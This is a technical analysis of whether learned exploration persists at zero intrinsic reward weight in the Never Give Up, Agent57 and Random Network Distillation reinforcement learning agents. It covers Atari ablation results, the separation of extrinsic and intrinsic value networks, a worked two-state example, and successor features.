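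Published videos show the exploratory and exploitative policies of both Never Give Up and Agent57 in Surround and Ice Hockey. These are the closest the two papers come to showing behavior at the two ends of the policy family. According to the accompanying commentary, the exploratory policy in Ice Hockey moves around the rink looking for new configurations and does not try to score, and Never Give Up's single architecture could not learn both policies at once. This supports the diagnosis that learning failed. But a few example episodes cannot establish how often the zero-weight policy explores, and the commentary gives no counts of rooms, positions or detours.

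A perfect score does not show that an agent has stopped exploring. In Chopper Command, Never Give Up and both versions of R2D2 all average exactly 999,900, and in Seaquest all three average 999,999. These appear to be the limits of the score counter. An agent that has reached such a limit could spend any remaining time exploring without changing its score. Episodes can last up to 30 minutes of game time, and in many games a detour does no harm unless it gets the player killed.

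Two further features of the evaluation limit what the gap between index 0 and index 31 can tell us.

One difference between the policies is the discount factor, which matters far more in some games than in Pong. In the Agent57 appendix, a version of R2D2 with a discount factor of 0.9999 instead of the usual 0.997 scores −4,596 in Skiing, close to the human reference of −4,337. Two versions with the usual factor score −10,784 and −14,576. None of these agents has any intrinsic reward. The gap between these discount factors is larger than the gap between the two ends of Never Give Up's family, but the result shows that a longer horizon alone can turn failure into competent play. In Pitfall!, where a reward may be hundreds of steps away, part of the curious policy's disadvantage could come from its shorter horizon. Comparing the zero-weight policy with R2D2 avoids this problem because both normally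 use 0.997.

Badia and colleagues report the highest average an agent reached at any point in training, and they say that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues did the same. This maximum doesn't show how the agent performed afterwards. A zero-weight policy that explored for most of training but played well for a short period would be scored on that period. If the maximum was also taken separately for each index, the two scores for a game may come from different points in training, and so from different network parameters.

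### Looking for measurements of behavior

Researchers can measure exploration without using the score. *Position* (2024), which argues that benchmark scores are a limited guide to how reinforcement learning algorithms work, contains a small example. The experiment used a grid of four connected rooms and six intrinsic weights from 0 to 5, and recorded the entropy of the state-action pairs the agent visited. This entropy is high when the agent spreads its visits over many situations and actions, and low when it repeats a few.

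A larger weight on the bonus led to higher entropy. The effect was strong at first and weakened as the bonus faded and the agents settled on the best route. At a weight of 5, the agent practically ignored the task until the bonus had decayed. The experiment trained a new agent for each weight, so the agent at weight zero had never been trained with the bonus. The results therefore show what higher weights do during learning, but not what happens when someone sets the weight to zero for an agent already trained with the bonus.

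Entropy is also an imperfect measure of exploration, since an agent can move around a lot without learning much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) defines exploration by what could be learned from the record of an agent's actions and observations. One policy explores at least as well as another if some randomized processing can turn its record into one with the same distribution as the other policy's record in the same world. The first policy may take longer to collect its record.

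The paper illustrates this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings, regardless of what the agent does. A policy that inspects the machine at the start gets an answer and also hears whether the alarm rings. From that record, one can work out what a policy that took other actions would have observed, by following the other policy's rule for choosing actions and copying over the alarm observations. The record of a policy that skipped the inspection has no answer to copy, so one can't use it to work out what the inspecting policy would have observed.

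In an Atari game with predictable rooms, this definition would give an agent the same credit for walking between two rooms once or a hundred times, and more credit for visiting ten rooms. Entropy might rank the first two cases differently. Neither measure uses the return, so a zero-weight policy and a baseline trained without intrinsic reward could earn the same game score and still differ widely on either measure.

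No published rerun of Never Give Up seems to have applied a measure of this kind at weight zero. The later runs for *Agent57* added a second set of scores and the videos. Hernandez and colleagues rebuilt parts of the agent for their game of tag, but left out the input that lets one network learn policies for a family of weights. They tried a weight of zero when choosing their settings, but they report only returns, which were highest and most stable at 0.1. Without that input, their agent at weight zero had never been trained with intrinsic reward.

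## Agent57: separate networks for intrinsic and extrinsic value

Agent57 gives each reward its own network, which should reduce Never Give Up's deficits at weight zero if interference inside a shared network caused them. Badia and colleagues also added a controller that chooses which policy to run, and lengthened the training sequences from 80 steps to 160. The separate networks are the most informative change for testing whether learned exploration persists, because they leave every policy's objective the same and alter only the parameters that learn it.

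### Two networks with one target policy

For each policy index j, Never Give Up's single network estimates the value of the mixed reward $r^e + \beta_j r^i$. Agent57 replaces it with a sum:

$$Q(x,a,j) = Q_e(x,a,j) + \beta_j\, Q_i(x,a,j)$$

$Q_e$ and $Q_i$ are two networks with the same architecture but separate parameters. The learner draws a batch of sequences from the replay buffer and uses it to train both $Q_e$ on the game score and $Q_i$ on the intrinsic reward. Both networks bootstrap from the same target policy, which picks the action with the highest sum.

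Suppose the next state offers two doors and $\beta_j$ is 0.3. The left door has an extrinsic value of 2 and an intrinsic value of 10, so its combined value is $2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5$. The right door has an extrinsic value of 3 and an intrinsic value of 1, so its combined value is 3.3. The target policy chooses the left door, so the extrinsic network bootstraps from 2, even though the right door has an extrinsic value of 3. When $\beta_j$ is positive, the extrinsic network therefore estimates the score of a policy that also seeks intrinsic reward, which may be well below the best possible score.

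At index 0 the weight is zero, so the intrinsic network does not affect the action. The extrinsic network at this index trains on the score alone, with a target policy that is greedy for the score, as Never Give Up's single network did. Running the agent at index 31 and ignoring its intrinsic network would change only the weighting, because the extrinsic network would still have been trained under a policy that also sought intrinsic reward.

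With separate networks, the intrinsic reward never enters the extrinsic network's training targets, which removes one way it could influence the zero-weight policy. It could still have an influence in other ways, because the extrinsic network uses one set of parameters to evaluate all 32 policies, most of which give weight to intrinsic reward, and receives the previous step's intrinsic reward as an input.

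The intrinsic network also trains at index 0, even though its output has no effect there. It learns to predict how much novelty the zero-weight policy will encounter. That prediction would roughly measure how much the agent still explores with the weight at zero, but Badia and colleagues don't report it.

### Why the split should change nothing

In an appendix, Badia and colleagues prove that the two critics reach the same optimal values as one critic trained on the mixed reward. The proof treats learning as value iteration, a procedure that keeps an exact value for every state and action in a table and updates the whole table in rounds. Write $P^{\pi}Q$ for the value expected at the next step if policy π picks the next action. With a single critic and reward r, round k is

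$$\pi_k = \text{greedy}(Q_k), \qquad Q_{k+1} = r + \gamma P^{\pi_k} Q_k$$

By a standard result, this converges to the optimal values for r from any starting table. With two critics, the round becomes

$$\pi_k = \text{greedy}(Q^e_k + \beta Q^i_k)$$

$$Q^e_{k+1} = r^e + \gamma P^{\pi_k} Q^e_k, \qquad Q^i_{k+1} = r^i + \gamma P^{\pi_k} Q^i_k$$

Multiplying the intrinsic update by β and adding it to the extrinsic one gives

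$$Q^e_{k+1} + \beta Q^i_{k+1} = (r^e + \beta r^i) + \gamma P^{\pi_k}(Q^e_k + \beta Q^i_k)$$

This is the single critic's update applied to the sum. The policy is greedy on the sum, so the sum converges to the optimal values for the mixed reward. If the two starting tables add up to the single critic's starting table, the two agents also have the same policy in every round.

The addition works because both updates contain the same $P^{\pi_k}$. If each critic followed its own greedy policy instead, the sum could exceed the return that any single policy can collect. Take β = 1 and a room with two exits, one giving only an extrinsic reward of 1 and the other only an intrinsic reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, the separately greedy critics' values for the room add up to 2, but the agent can leave by only one exit and gets 1. It would therefore choose this room over a corridor that gives 0.75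 of each reward, even though the corridor's total of 1.5 is higher than what the agent can collect from the room.

Other work on splitting rewards has run into the same issue. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that combining individually optimized value functions does not guarantee optimality. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), which trains a separate network for each part of a robot's reward, avoids the problem as Agent57 does, by bootstrapping every network from the action with the highest summed value.

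In theory, then, the split changes no behavior at any index, so any improvement must come from easier learning. Badia and colleagues expect an improvement because each network can adapt to the size and variability of its own reward. The optimizer, Adam, also keeps separate gradient statistics for the two networks. Adam divides each parameter's updates by the size of its recent gradients, so in a shared network, large errors about a frequent intrinsic bonus can shrink the updates for a rare extrinsic reward.

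The proof covers Agent57 only approximately. The agent trains on squashed values, which keep the network's outputs small (a value of 10,000 becomes about 109). Badia and colleagues prove a second version of the result for squashed values, but it requires unsquashing the two values before adding them, and Agent57 adds them while they are still squashed. They conjecture that Agent57 therefore optimizes some nonlinear combination of the two rewards. At weight zero this makes no difference, because squashing preserves the order of the values, so the best action stays the same. In their tests on ten games, the two ways of adding performed about equally well.

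A more serious gap is that the proof assumes the values are stored in a table. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* that the guarantee doesn't generally hold for neural networks. They also found that separate outputs for the two values no longer mattered once they had stabilized training in other ways. This fits the view that the split helps the agent learn but doesn't change its objective.

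Splitting the value function can help even in the tabular setting when the two parts have different target policies. Rezan (2025), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Intrinsic Motivation Methods*, added a second table trained only on extrinsic reward and found that this performed better than one mixed table and was less sensitive to the intrinsic weight. The second table corresponds to index 0, which Never Give Up already had.

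### The random coin experiment

Badia and colleagues tested the split in "random coin", an empty room of 15 by 15 squares where the agent and a coin appear at random places at the start of each episode. The agent moves up, down, left or right. Stepping on the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. The researchers trained Never Give Up for 150 million frames with one network and with two, for several values of β, the largest weight on intrinsic reward in the family of policies. They then compared the extrinsic returns of the policy with zero weight and the one with weight β.

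The best way to earn the point is to walk straight to the coin, which takes about ten steps on average. For a curious policy the coin is a bad bargain, because it ends the episode and with it all further novelty. The room has 225 squares, so an agent can't even visit all of them in 200 steps. With the bonus settings from Atari and a discount factor of 0.99, 200 steps of the minimum bonus are worth about 27β. A coin worth 1 loses to that once β exceeds roughly 0.04, and unvisited squares pay more than the minimum. (Strictly, the curious policy should take the coin on the very last step, if it can keep count.)

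If the episode continued after the agent collected the coin, the two policies would no longer conflict. Both could first collect the coin as fast as possible, and the curious one could then explore the rest of the room.

With one network, the zero-weight policy became worse at solving the task as β grew, while using two networks made it far more robust to the choice of β. The reward at index 0 doesn't contain β, so a larger β can't make the coin less rewarding for the zero-weight policy. The harm must come from training the other 31 policies, probably through the parameters they share with it. Training data is a less likely cause. A curious policy that fills 200 steps per episode does take up many more training frames than one that finishes in ten, but the two-network version has the same imbalance and is still robust to β.

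Badia and colleagues attribute the failure to the range of values that one network must represent. At β = 0.3, wandering has a value of at least 8 under the most curious policy. At index 0, a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the route, which lowers the value by about 0.006 at a discount factor of 0.997. The same parameters must therefore produce values of 8 or more at one index and accurately represent differences less than a thousandth as large at another. With separate networks, no correct extrinsic value is above 1 at any index, because the coin is the only source of points.

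This is the clearest evidence so far that training with curiosity can change what an agent does at weight zero, but it does not show that the agent is still curious. A zero-weight policy that misses the coin may have inherited the habit of steering around it, or may have failed to learn the way. A return below that of random play would suggest avoidance, because a random walk reaches the coin in some episodes. A count of how often the agent stood next to the coin and turned away would be better evidence. Badia and colleagues report only the returns of the two trained policies.

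### Surround and the other ablations

On Atari, the largest effect of the split is in Surround, where the zero-weight policy of Never Give Up lost nearly every round. Badia and colleagues compare the game to random coin, since scoring a point there also cuts exploration short. Their ablations make it possible to separate the effect of the two networks from that of the controller (a bandit algorithm that selects the policy index):

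| Surround score | One network | Two networks |
|---|---|---|
| All indices used equally | −9.32 | 9.77 |
| Bandit selects the index | −7.57 | 9.60 |

R2D2 (Retrace), the baseline that never uses intrinsic reward, scores 9.96. Two separate networks without the bandit nearly match it at 9.77, while the bandit alone barely helps. The 9.77 should be a score with zero intrinsic weight, because that version has no bandit to choose another index. The length of the training sequences also makes little difference here, since Agent57 scores 9.60 with short sequences and the full agent scores 9.50.

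The Never Give Up scores in these tables come from the later runs, so Surround stands at −9.32 and not at the original −9.6.

According to the commentary on the videos published with Agent57, the agent's exploratory policy also beats the human reference score in Surround, which complicates the comparison with random coin. If curiosity and scoring conflicted in Surround as they do in random coin, a curious policy that had learned its objective well should play badly. So the conflict in Surround may be milder than Badia and colleagues suppose, and Never Give Up may have failed there more because its learning was unstable than because its policy favored exploration over scoring. In Ice Hockey, by contrast, Agent57's exploratory and exploitative policies perform very differently.

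Two milder deficits also shrink with separate networks. Pong rises from 19.85 to a perfect 21, and Freeway from 28.7 to 32.9, against 33.5 for the baseline. Unless this version trained for much longer, a lack of data at index 0 can't be the main cause of these deficits, because it still divides its experience among 32 policies. Longer training sequences probably don't explain the improvements either. The version with a bandit and one network scores only 26.4 in Freeway, though its high score in Solaris, where sequence length matters a great deal, suggests that it also trained on long sequences.

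On Private Eye, by contrast, Never Give Up averages 100,314 with one network and 63,953 with two, a drop larger than the two margins of error combined. Badia and colleagues write that the split "does not show worse performance on any of the 10 games" in their test set, which seems inconsistent with these averages. With three runs per version, the drop could be due to chance. The split could also have caused it, since a network that no longer trains on the intrinsic reward may learn less about rooms where there are no points to earn.

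Most summary figures in the Agent57 paper use capped scores, which are human-normalized scores cut off at 0% and 100%. Across the ten games in the table, the average capped score is about 76% for Never Give Up and 89% for the version with separate networks. Surround accounts for nearly 10 points of the roughly 13-point difference. Most of the rest comes from Solaris, where longer sequences alone raise R2D2 (Retrace)'s score from 6,566 to 52,501, so separating the networks may explain little of the gain on that game.

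Removing the split from the full Agent57 lowers the score more. Badia and colleagues report a drop in capped score of more than 20%, though the averages in their table imply a slightly smaller one, from 100% to about 81%. Surround accounts for almost half of this drop, and Pitfall! and Private Eye for most of the rest. In Private Eye, two networks therefore do better than one when a bandit picks the index but worse when all indices get equal use, which makes chance a more likely explanation for the lower score without the bandit.

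### Which deficits remain

For the other 47 games there is no version that differs from Never Give Up only in having separate networks. There is only the complete Agent57, compared here with the never-curious baseline and with R2D2 (bandit), which uses the same kind of bandit to choose among discount factors but has no intrinsic reward:

| Game | Never Give Up | Agent57 | R2D2 (Retrace) | R2D2 (bandit) |
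|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | −12.6 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Tennis | 11.1 | 23.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Fishing Derby | 34.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Ice Hockey | −3.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Robotank | 11.6 | 127.3 | 143.6 | 144.0 |

Under the 10% rule used earlier for Never Give Up, the number of games with a deficit against R2D2 (Retrace) falls from 20 to 6: Asteroids, Centipede, Ice Hockey, Name This Game, Robotank and Time Pilot. The drop is largest among games with small rewards, from 10 to 2 (Ice Hockey and Robotank).

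This is what one would expect if a frequent bonus had been outweighing rare single points in a shared network. But Agent57 differs from Never Give Up in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm that explanation. It has the bandit, longer sequences and higher discount factors, and according to Kapturowski and colleagues it trained for 90 billion frames, against 35 billion for the original Never Give Up.

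Agent57 keeps 77% of the baseline's lead over random play in Ice Hockey and 88% in Robotank, while Never Give Up kept less than 10% in both. The bandit is unlikely to be responsible for the remaining shortfall, because R2D2 (bandit) matches the baseline in both games. The curious policies are probably the main cause. They still take up part of the extrinsic network's capacity and use experience that the never-curious agents use entirely for scoring. Some leftover exploration may also contribute, but it isn't needed to explain a shortfall this size.

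### The bandit that selects the index

In the full Agent57, an algorithm picks whichever index has been scoring best, whereas in Never Give Up a user sets the index to 0 for a test. The full Agent57's scores are therefore also not necessarily obtained with zero weight on intrinsic reward.

Agent57 treats the choice of index as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each of the 32 indices is one machine, and its payout is the game score of an episode played at that index. During training, each of the 256 copies of the agent runs its own bandit. Half the time, the bandit selects an index at random. Otherwise, it selects the index with the highest average score over the last 160 episodes, plus a small bonus for indices it has rarely tried. A single index can thus be used in about half of the episodes, whereas Never Give Up used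 each index in about 3%.

In DeepMind's announcement of Agent57, Badia and colleagues explain that they use the bandit partly because much of the experience from curious policies stops being useful once the agent has explored all the relevant parts of a game. In their paper, they say the bandit also offers a natural way to choose which policy to use for evaluation.

A separate evaluator keeps its own bandit, with a much longer memory of 3,600 episodes. The evaluator alternates between five episodes that update the bandit's averages and five played at the index with the best average. The reported score comes from the second set. This procedure does not require the intrinsic reward weight to be zero.

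The β of the policies the evaluator selects varies by game. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, it starts with high-β policies and moves toward lower β as training goes on. In Hero, it generally selects a high β throughout. Agent57 averages 114,736 in Hero, about twice the 54,968 of R2D2 (Retrace), and it probably earned that score with a policy trained to seek novelty. The result may show that intrinsic reward is useful in Hero, but it doesn't show whether learned exploration persists when β is zero.

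Even the usefulness is uncertain, because the discount factor again changes along with the weight, from 0.9999 at index 0 to 0.99 at index 31. A preference for the high-weight end of the family could therefore be due to its shorter horizon. Never Give Up scored about the same in Hero at both ends of its family (69,400 at weight zero and 64,200 at 0.3), so the weight may not matter much in that game.

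At the other end, the effects of the intrinsic reward weight and the discount factor are easier to separate. Indices 0 to 7 all have weights below 0.0015, but their discount factors range from 0.997 to 0.9999, so the bandit can choose a horizon with almost no intrinsic reward. In Skiing, where a longer horizon was enough for R2D2 to play well without intrinsic reward, the bandit quickly settles on a high discount factor, and the score improves from Never Give Up's −24,271 to −4,203.

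Selecting the index by score also hides evidence about whether exploration persists. If the zero-weight policy still explored in some game and lost points as a result, the bandit would tend to choose another index, and the table would show only the better result. Reporting the maximum over training is a second form of selection. The version with separate networks and no bandit avoids the first, but its scores cover only ten games, which don't include Ice Hockey or Robotank.

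## A worked example: zeroing the weight in a critic trained under a curious policy

If a user ran Agent57 at a curious index and ignored its intrinsic network, the agent would act on extrinsic value alone but could still do badly at the task. An example invented for this report, with two decisions, no discounting and an intrinsic weight of β = 1, shows why.

In state S, the agent can go Left, which ends the episode with an extrinsic reward of 4, or Right, which gives no reward and leads to state M. In M, it can Collect, which ends the episode with an extrinsic reward of 10, or Wander, which ends it with an intrinsic reward of 20. The best plan for the task is to go Right and then Collect.

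### Values under the curious policy

It is easiest to work backward from M. With β = 1, Collect is worth 10 and Wander 20, so the curious policy wanders. Going Right from S is therefore worth 20 in total, against 4 for Left, so the curious policy goes Right. A critic with exact values for this policy contains these numbers:

| State and action | Extrinsic value | Intrinsic value | Sum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
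| S, Left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| S, Right | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| M, Collect | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| M, Wander | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The important entry is the extrinsic value of 0 for going Right. M contains 10 points, but the critic estimates what the agent will score if it keeps following the curious policy, and under that policy the agent wanders without collecting them. The zero is correct for that policy, so more training under it would not change the estimate.

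If β is set to 0 in the rule that picks the action and the critic is left unchanged, the agent in S compares 4 with 0, goes Left and earns 4. It would now collect in M, because 10 is more than 0, but it never reaches M. A critic trained at β = 0 from the start has a value of 10 for going Right, so its agent goes Right, collects and earns 10. Both agents act with zero weight on curiosity and have exact values. They differ only in the target policy of their critics.

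Curiosity has had a lasting effect here, which is that the agent avoids M because its values still reflect a policy that would waste the visit. The agent doesn't linger in M or look for anything new, which is what people usually worry about. Anyone checking for a leftover exploration habit would see an agent that explores less than the best task policy does, and might conclude that curiosity had left no trace. A test that started in M would miss the problem.

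The agent would do better if the user waited until M to set β to 0. With β still at 1 in S, it would go Right, collect and earn 10.

### Why not give the extrinsic head its own target?

If the extrinsic head bootstrapped from its own best action instead of the curious policy's action, its value for going Right would be 10, and zeroing β would work at once. But the two heads' values for going Right would then add up to 30, which is more than any policy can collect. Agent57's shared target policy prevents this problem.

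Russell and Zimdars (2003) examined this choice in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where several subagents each learn values for their own part of the reward and an arbitrator chooses actions using the sum. The agent reaches a globally optimal policy if each subagent uses Sarsa, which bootstraps from the action the whole agent takes next, but a worse policy if each uses Q-learning on its own reward. The shared target policy therefore makes the sum correct, but it also makes the extrinsic head misleading once the intrinsic head is removed. An agent that needs both a correct sum and a correct task policy has to learn another set of extrinsic values, as Agent57 does at index 0.

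### Repairing the choice

After the switch, the agent's policy is to go Left in S and collect in M. Evaluating this new policy changes one number in the extrinsic column. The value of going Right rises from 0 to 10, because an agent that reached M would now collect. Acting greedily on the new values gives Right and then Collect, which is the best policy for the task.

In Q-learning this takes a single update. With a step size of 1, the transition from S to M sets the value of Right to 0 + max(10, 0) = 10. But the agent can make this update only if its training data includes that transition. If it trains only on what it does after the switch and never acts at random, it goes Left every time and never corrects the mistake. A replay buffer that still holds the curious policy's games would fix this by supplying the transition.

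Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) propose a similar remedy from neuroscience in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. They study the successor representation, which stores how often an agent expects to visit each state under its current policy. It lets an agent adjust to some changes in reward immediately, but fails when the stored expectations are out of date. Their remedy is to update those expectations, either when the agent makes a choice or offline by replaying past experience.

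One round of evaluation is enough here only because the example is short. Suppose another room comes before S, with an exit that gives a reward of 5 and a door that leads to S. The curious policy uses the door, but after the switch the agent takes the exit. Re-evaluation raises the value of going Right in S to 10, but the door's value is still only 4, because the policy being evaluated goes Left in S. The agent takes the exit again, and the door's value reaches 10 only after a second round.

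Alternating evaluation and improvement in this way is called policy iteration. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) point out that values for a fixed policy don't directly reveal the optimal choices, and that an agent using the successor representation has to keep re-solving for the values and the choices until both stop changing. In a long game this could require a lot of retraining, which a user who sets β to zero at test time doesn't do.

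### When zeroing the weight changes nothing

Now suppose Wander gives an extrinsic reward of 12 as well as its intrinsic reward of 20. The curious policy still goes Right and wanders, for a total of 32. The extrinsic values are 4 for Left, 12 for Right, 10 for Collect and 12 for Wander. With β set to 0, the agent goes Right, wanders and receives 12.

The agent behaves the same way at both weights, as it should, since 12 is the most that any policy can earn. Wandering is now the best way to score, but someone who knew only that the agent had learned to wander for novelty, and still wandered without the bonus, might mistake it for a habit.

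This holds in general when the values are exact. If setting β to 0 changes no action in any state, the curious policy is already greedy for its own extrinsic values. Those values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which every state is worth as much as its best action, so the policy is optimal for the task. For a reweighted critic, unchanged behavior would therefore be evidence that the exploratory behavior also maximizes extrinsic return, not that the switch is broken. The inference is weaker for a neural network, whose values are estimates. It is also of little use in states where several actions have the same extrinsic value, because the agent can keep wandering there without reducing its extrinsic return.

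### What one greedy step guarantees

Setting β to 0 in a curious critic is one step of policy improvement. Write π for the curious policy and π′ for the policy that takes the action with the highest $Q_e^\pi$ in every state. Bellman's policy improvement theorem gives

$$Q_e^{\pi'}(s,a) \ge Q_e^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Taking the greedy action once and then following π is at least as good as following π throughout, because the greedy action is the best first action if the agent follows π afterwards. By the same reasoning, taking two greedy actions before returning to π is at least as good as taking one, and so on, so always acting greedily is at least as good as following π.

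However, the new policy may not be optimal. In the original example it earns 4, more than the curious policy's 0 but less than the maximum of 10.

There is also a limit on how bad the shortfall can be, provided the curious policy is optimal for its own mixed reward. Let $V_e$ and $V_i$ be the extrinsic and intrinsic returns from the start, and π* the best policy for the task. On the mixed reward, π does at least as well as π*, so

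$$V_e^{\pi} + \beta V_i^{\pi} \ge V_e^{\pi^*} + \beta V_i^{\pi^*}$$

$$V_e^{\pi^*} - V_e^{\pi} \le \beta\,(V_i^{\pi} - V_i^{\pi^*})$$

A curious policy never gives up more points than the extra novelty is worth to it. In the example, it gives up 10 points for novelty worth 20, and the greedy step reduces the loss to 6. If β were 0.3, the novelty would be worth only 6, so the curious policy would collect the 10 points and zeroing the weight would do no harm.

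### Successor features and a library of policies

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed a general method for changing an agent's reward without retraining it, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features φ with weights w, so that

$$r = \phi^\top w, \qquad Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The vector $\psi^\pi$ contains the successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature under π. Inserting a new task's weights is enough to value π on that task. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, a 2018 follow-up by Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, shows that the features can themselves be rewards, in which case the successor features are ordinary action values.

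A critic with an extrinsic and an intrinsic head is therefore a small successor-feature model, with φ = (r^e, r^i) and w = (1, β). Zeroing the weight changes w to (1, 0) but doesn't change the successor features ψ, which were learned for the curious policy.

More recent notation makes the distinction explicit. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) writes the value as Q(s, a, w, z), where w gives the reward weights and z identifies the policy. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026), which extends successor features to teams of agents, calls w and z the task axis and the policy axis. In the example, with w = (1, 0), going Right from S has a value of 0 if z is the curious policy and 10 if z is the best task policy. An instruction to "set curiosity to zero" specifies w but not z.

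If one stored policy is a poor guide to the new task, it helps to store several. Generalized policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in the 2016 paper, values every policy in a library on the new task and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_j Q_e^{\pi_j}(s,a)$$

With exact values, the result is at least as good as every policy in the library, and it can be better than all of them because it can draw on different policies in different states. Suppose the example's library also contains the policy trained at β = 0.3, which goes Right and collects. Its extrinsic value for going Right is 10, so the maximum over the two policies is 10 and the agent earns 10.

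Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss. For a library of policies that are each optimal for a mixed reward $r^e + \beta_j r^i$, the 2018 version of the bound becomes

$$Q_e^* - Q_e^\pi \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\min_j \beta_j \max |r^i| + \epsilon\right)$$

where ε is the largest error in any of the value estimates. The bound needs a discount factor below 1, so it doesn't apply to the undiscounted example, though the inequality in the previous section does.

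The bound is useful only when some policy in the library has a β close to zero. Take γ = 0.99 and an intrinsic reward of at most 10 per step. For a single policy with β = 0.3, the bound is 600 points, which is too loose to be useful for a game like Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. If the library includes a policy with β = 0.00003, the bound falls to 0.06 points. Errors matter more when β is this small, because an ε of 0.01 adds 2 points.

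### When reweighting works in practice

The guarantees are weak, but reweighting can work well when the stored policies are varied. Barreto and colleagues tested it on a sequence of 250 tasks in a four-room world, changing the rewards for three kinds of object every 20,000 steps. Their agent's average return was more than twice that of a method that reuses old policies without successor features. But the agent kept learning after each change, so the result doesn't come from reweighting alone. In a second experiment, they trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 targets, and it also performed well on 8 others for which it had no specialized policies.

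How well a single stored policy works depends on how much task reward it happens to collect. A policy that acted at random in M would collect the reward half the time, giving Right an extrinsic value of 5, compared with 4 for Left. With the weight zeroed, the agent would therefore go Right and collect the full 10 points. A random policy is a better starting point here than a curious one, which never collects the reward.

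*Reward Bases*, a 2024 paper by Millidge, Song and colleagues, models animal learning with a separate value function for each type of reward, such as food and water, weighted by the animal's current needs. The paper describes reweighting as instant generalization of the optimal value function, but the worked example shows that reweighted values still belong to the old policy. In the paper's illustration, the agent learned by moving at random on a small grid with three items, so each item contributed to the values. The model is also meant to explain an experiment in which rats had learned that one lever gave sugar juice and another gave very salty water. When researchers deprived the rats of salt for the first time, the rats went straight to the salt lever. Reweighting is enough for that choice because the reward follows directly, with no later decision that also has to change.

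Piray and Daw conclude that stored predictions help with replanning only if the new policy stays close to the old one. Their own model plans around a fixed default policy and penalizes departures from it, which makes the best choices much easier to compute. With a uniformly random default, it came close to the optimum in a decision tree with seven levels. If the default were a curious policy, the same penalty would bias the agent toward exploring even after its goals had changed, which is closer to a leftover habit than anything in the two-state example.

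A single step of policy improvement can beat a method that aims for the optimal policy, if the optimum is hard to learn. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines an established method that learns policies and their predicted futures together, so each keeps changing as the other does. The paper's alternative learns predictions for one fixed policy, then takes one greedy step for whatever reward the user supplies. Across ten control domains, it performed 24% better on average before any further training. However, the fixed policy was the one that gathered the data. A policy that actively passes up the task reward would be a harder place to start.

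### Index 0 in Agent57

Agent57 avoids the mistake in the example because index 0 has its own target policy. If Agent57 learned the example perfectly and the policy at index 31 wandered, $Q_e$(S, Right) would be 10 at index 0 and 0 at index 31. Selecting index 0 therefore changes both w and z.

But the extrinsic network serves all 32 indices. For the same image and action, it must output 10 at one index and 0 at another. Moving intrinsic value into a separate network doesn't remove this conflict, because both numbers are extrinsic values. Suppose training at the curious indices pulls the estimate at index 0 down from 10 toward 0. The agent goes Left once the estimate falls below 4, a drop of more than 60%. If Left gave 9 points, a drop of just over 10% would be enough.

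That would be interference, and as in the example it would make the agent avoid places where its curious policies pass up points. It could explain part of Agent57's remaining deficit in Ice Hockey, but Badia and colleagues don't report the value estimates needed to check. One would have to compare the extrinsic network's predictions at index 0 with the scores the agent then earned at that index, and look for underestimates in those places.

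Badia and colleagues mention the connection to successor features as a possible research direction. Agent57 follows one index for a whole episode, whereas generalized policy improvement would compare the extrinsic values at all 32 indices before every action. With exact values this would add nothing, because index 0 would already be optimal. With real networks it might help in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where Never Give Up scored lower at weight zero than at 0.3. Never Give Up could not use generalized policy improvement, because its single network outputs only the value of the mixed reward.

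There are two obstacles. The theorem assumes one discount factor, but Agent57's range from 0.99 to 0.9999, so a distant treasure counts for much less at some indices than at others. Taking the maximum of 32 estimates also favors overestimates. Barreto and colleagues noticed this risk in their own agent and dealt with it by continuing to train whichever value function had determined the action.

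## Random Network Distillation: value heads that do not choose the actions

In Never Give Up and Agent57, the agent selects actions using its action values, so changing the intrinsic weight affects its behavior immediately. The Random Network Distillation agent (Burda et al., 2018) selects actions with a separate actor that does not take the values as input. Its curiosity can't be switched off at test time because by then it exists only in the actor's action probabilities.

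### The bonus and the two heads

The agent's bonus is random network distillation, which Never Give Up later borrowed as its long-term factor. If f is the fixed random network and $\hat f$ the network that learns to predict its output, the intrinsic reward is the prediction error on the next state:

$$r^i_t = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Many older bonuses used the error in predicting the next state from the current state and action, which stays high wherever chance plays a part. Burda and colleagues trained an agent with such a bonus, keeping the rest of their design the same, and in Montezuma's Revenge it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway can't predict which room it will be in next, and the error never goes away. Random network distillation instead predicts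 the output of a fixed network, which involves no chance, so the error on familiar images can keep shrinking.

The critic estimates the value of a state with two heads, one for extrinsic reward and one for intrinsic reward. The default discount factor is 0.999 for the extrinsic head and 0.99 for the intrinsic head, so a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value in the extrinsic estimate and less than 1% in the intrinsic one.

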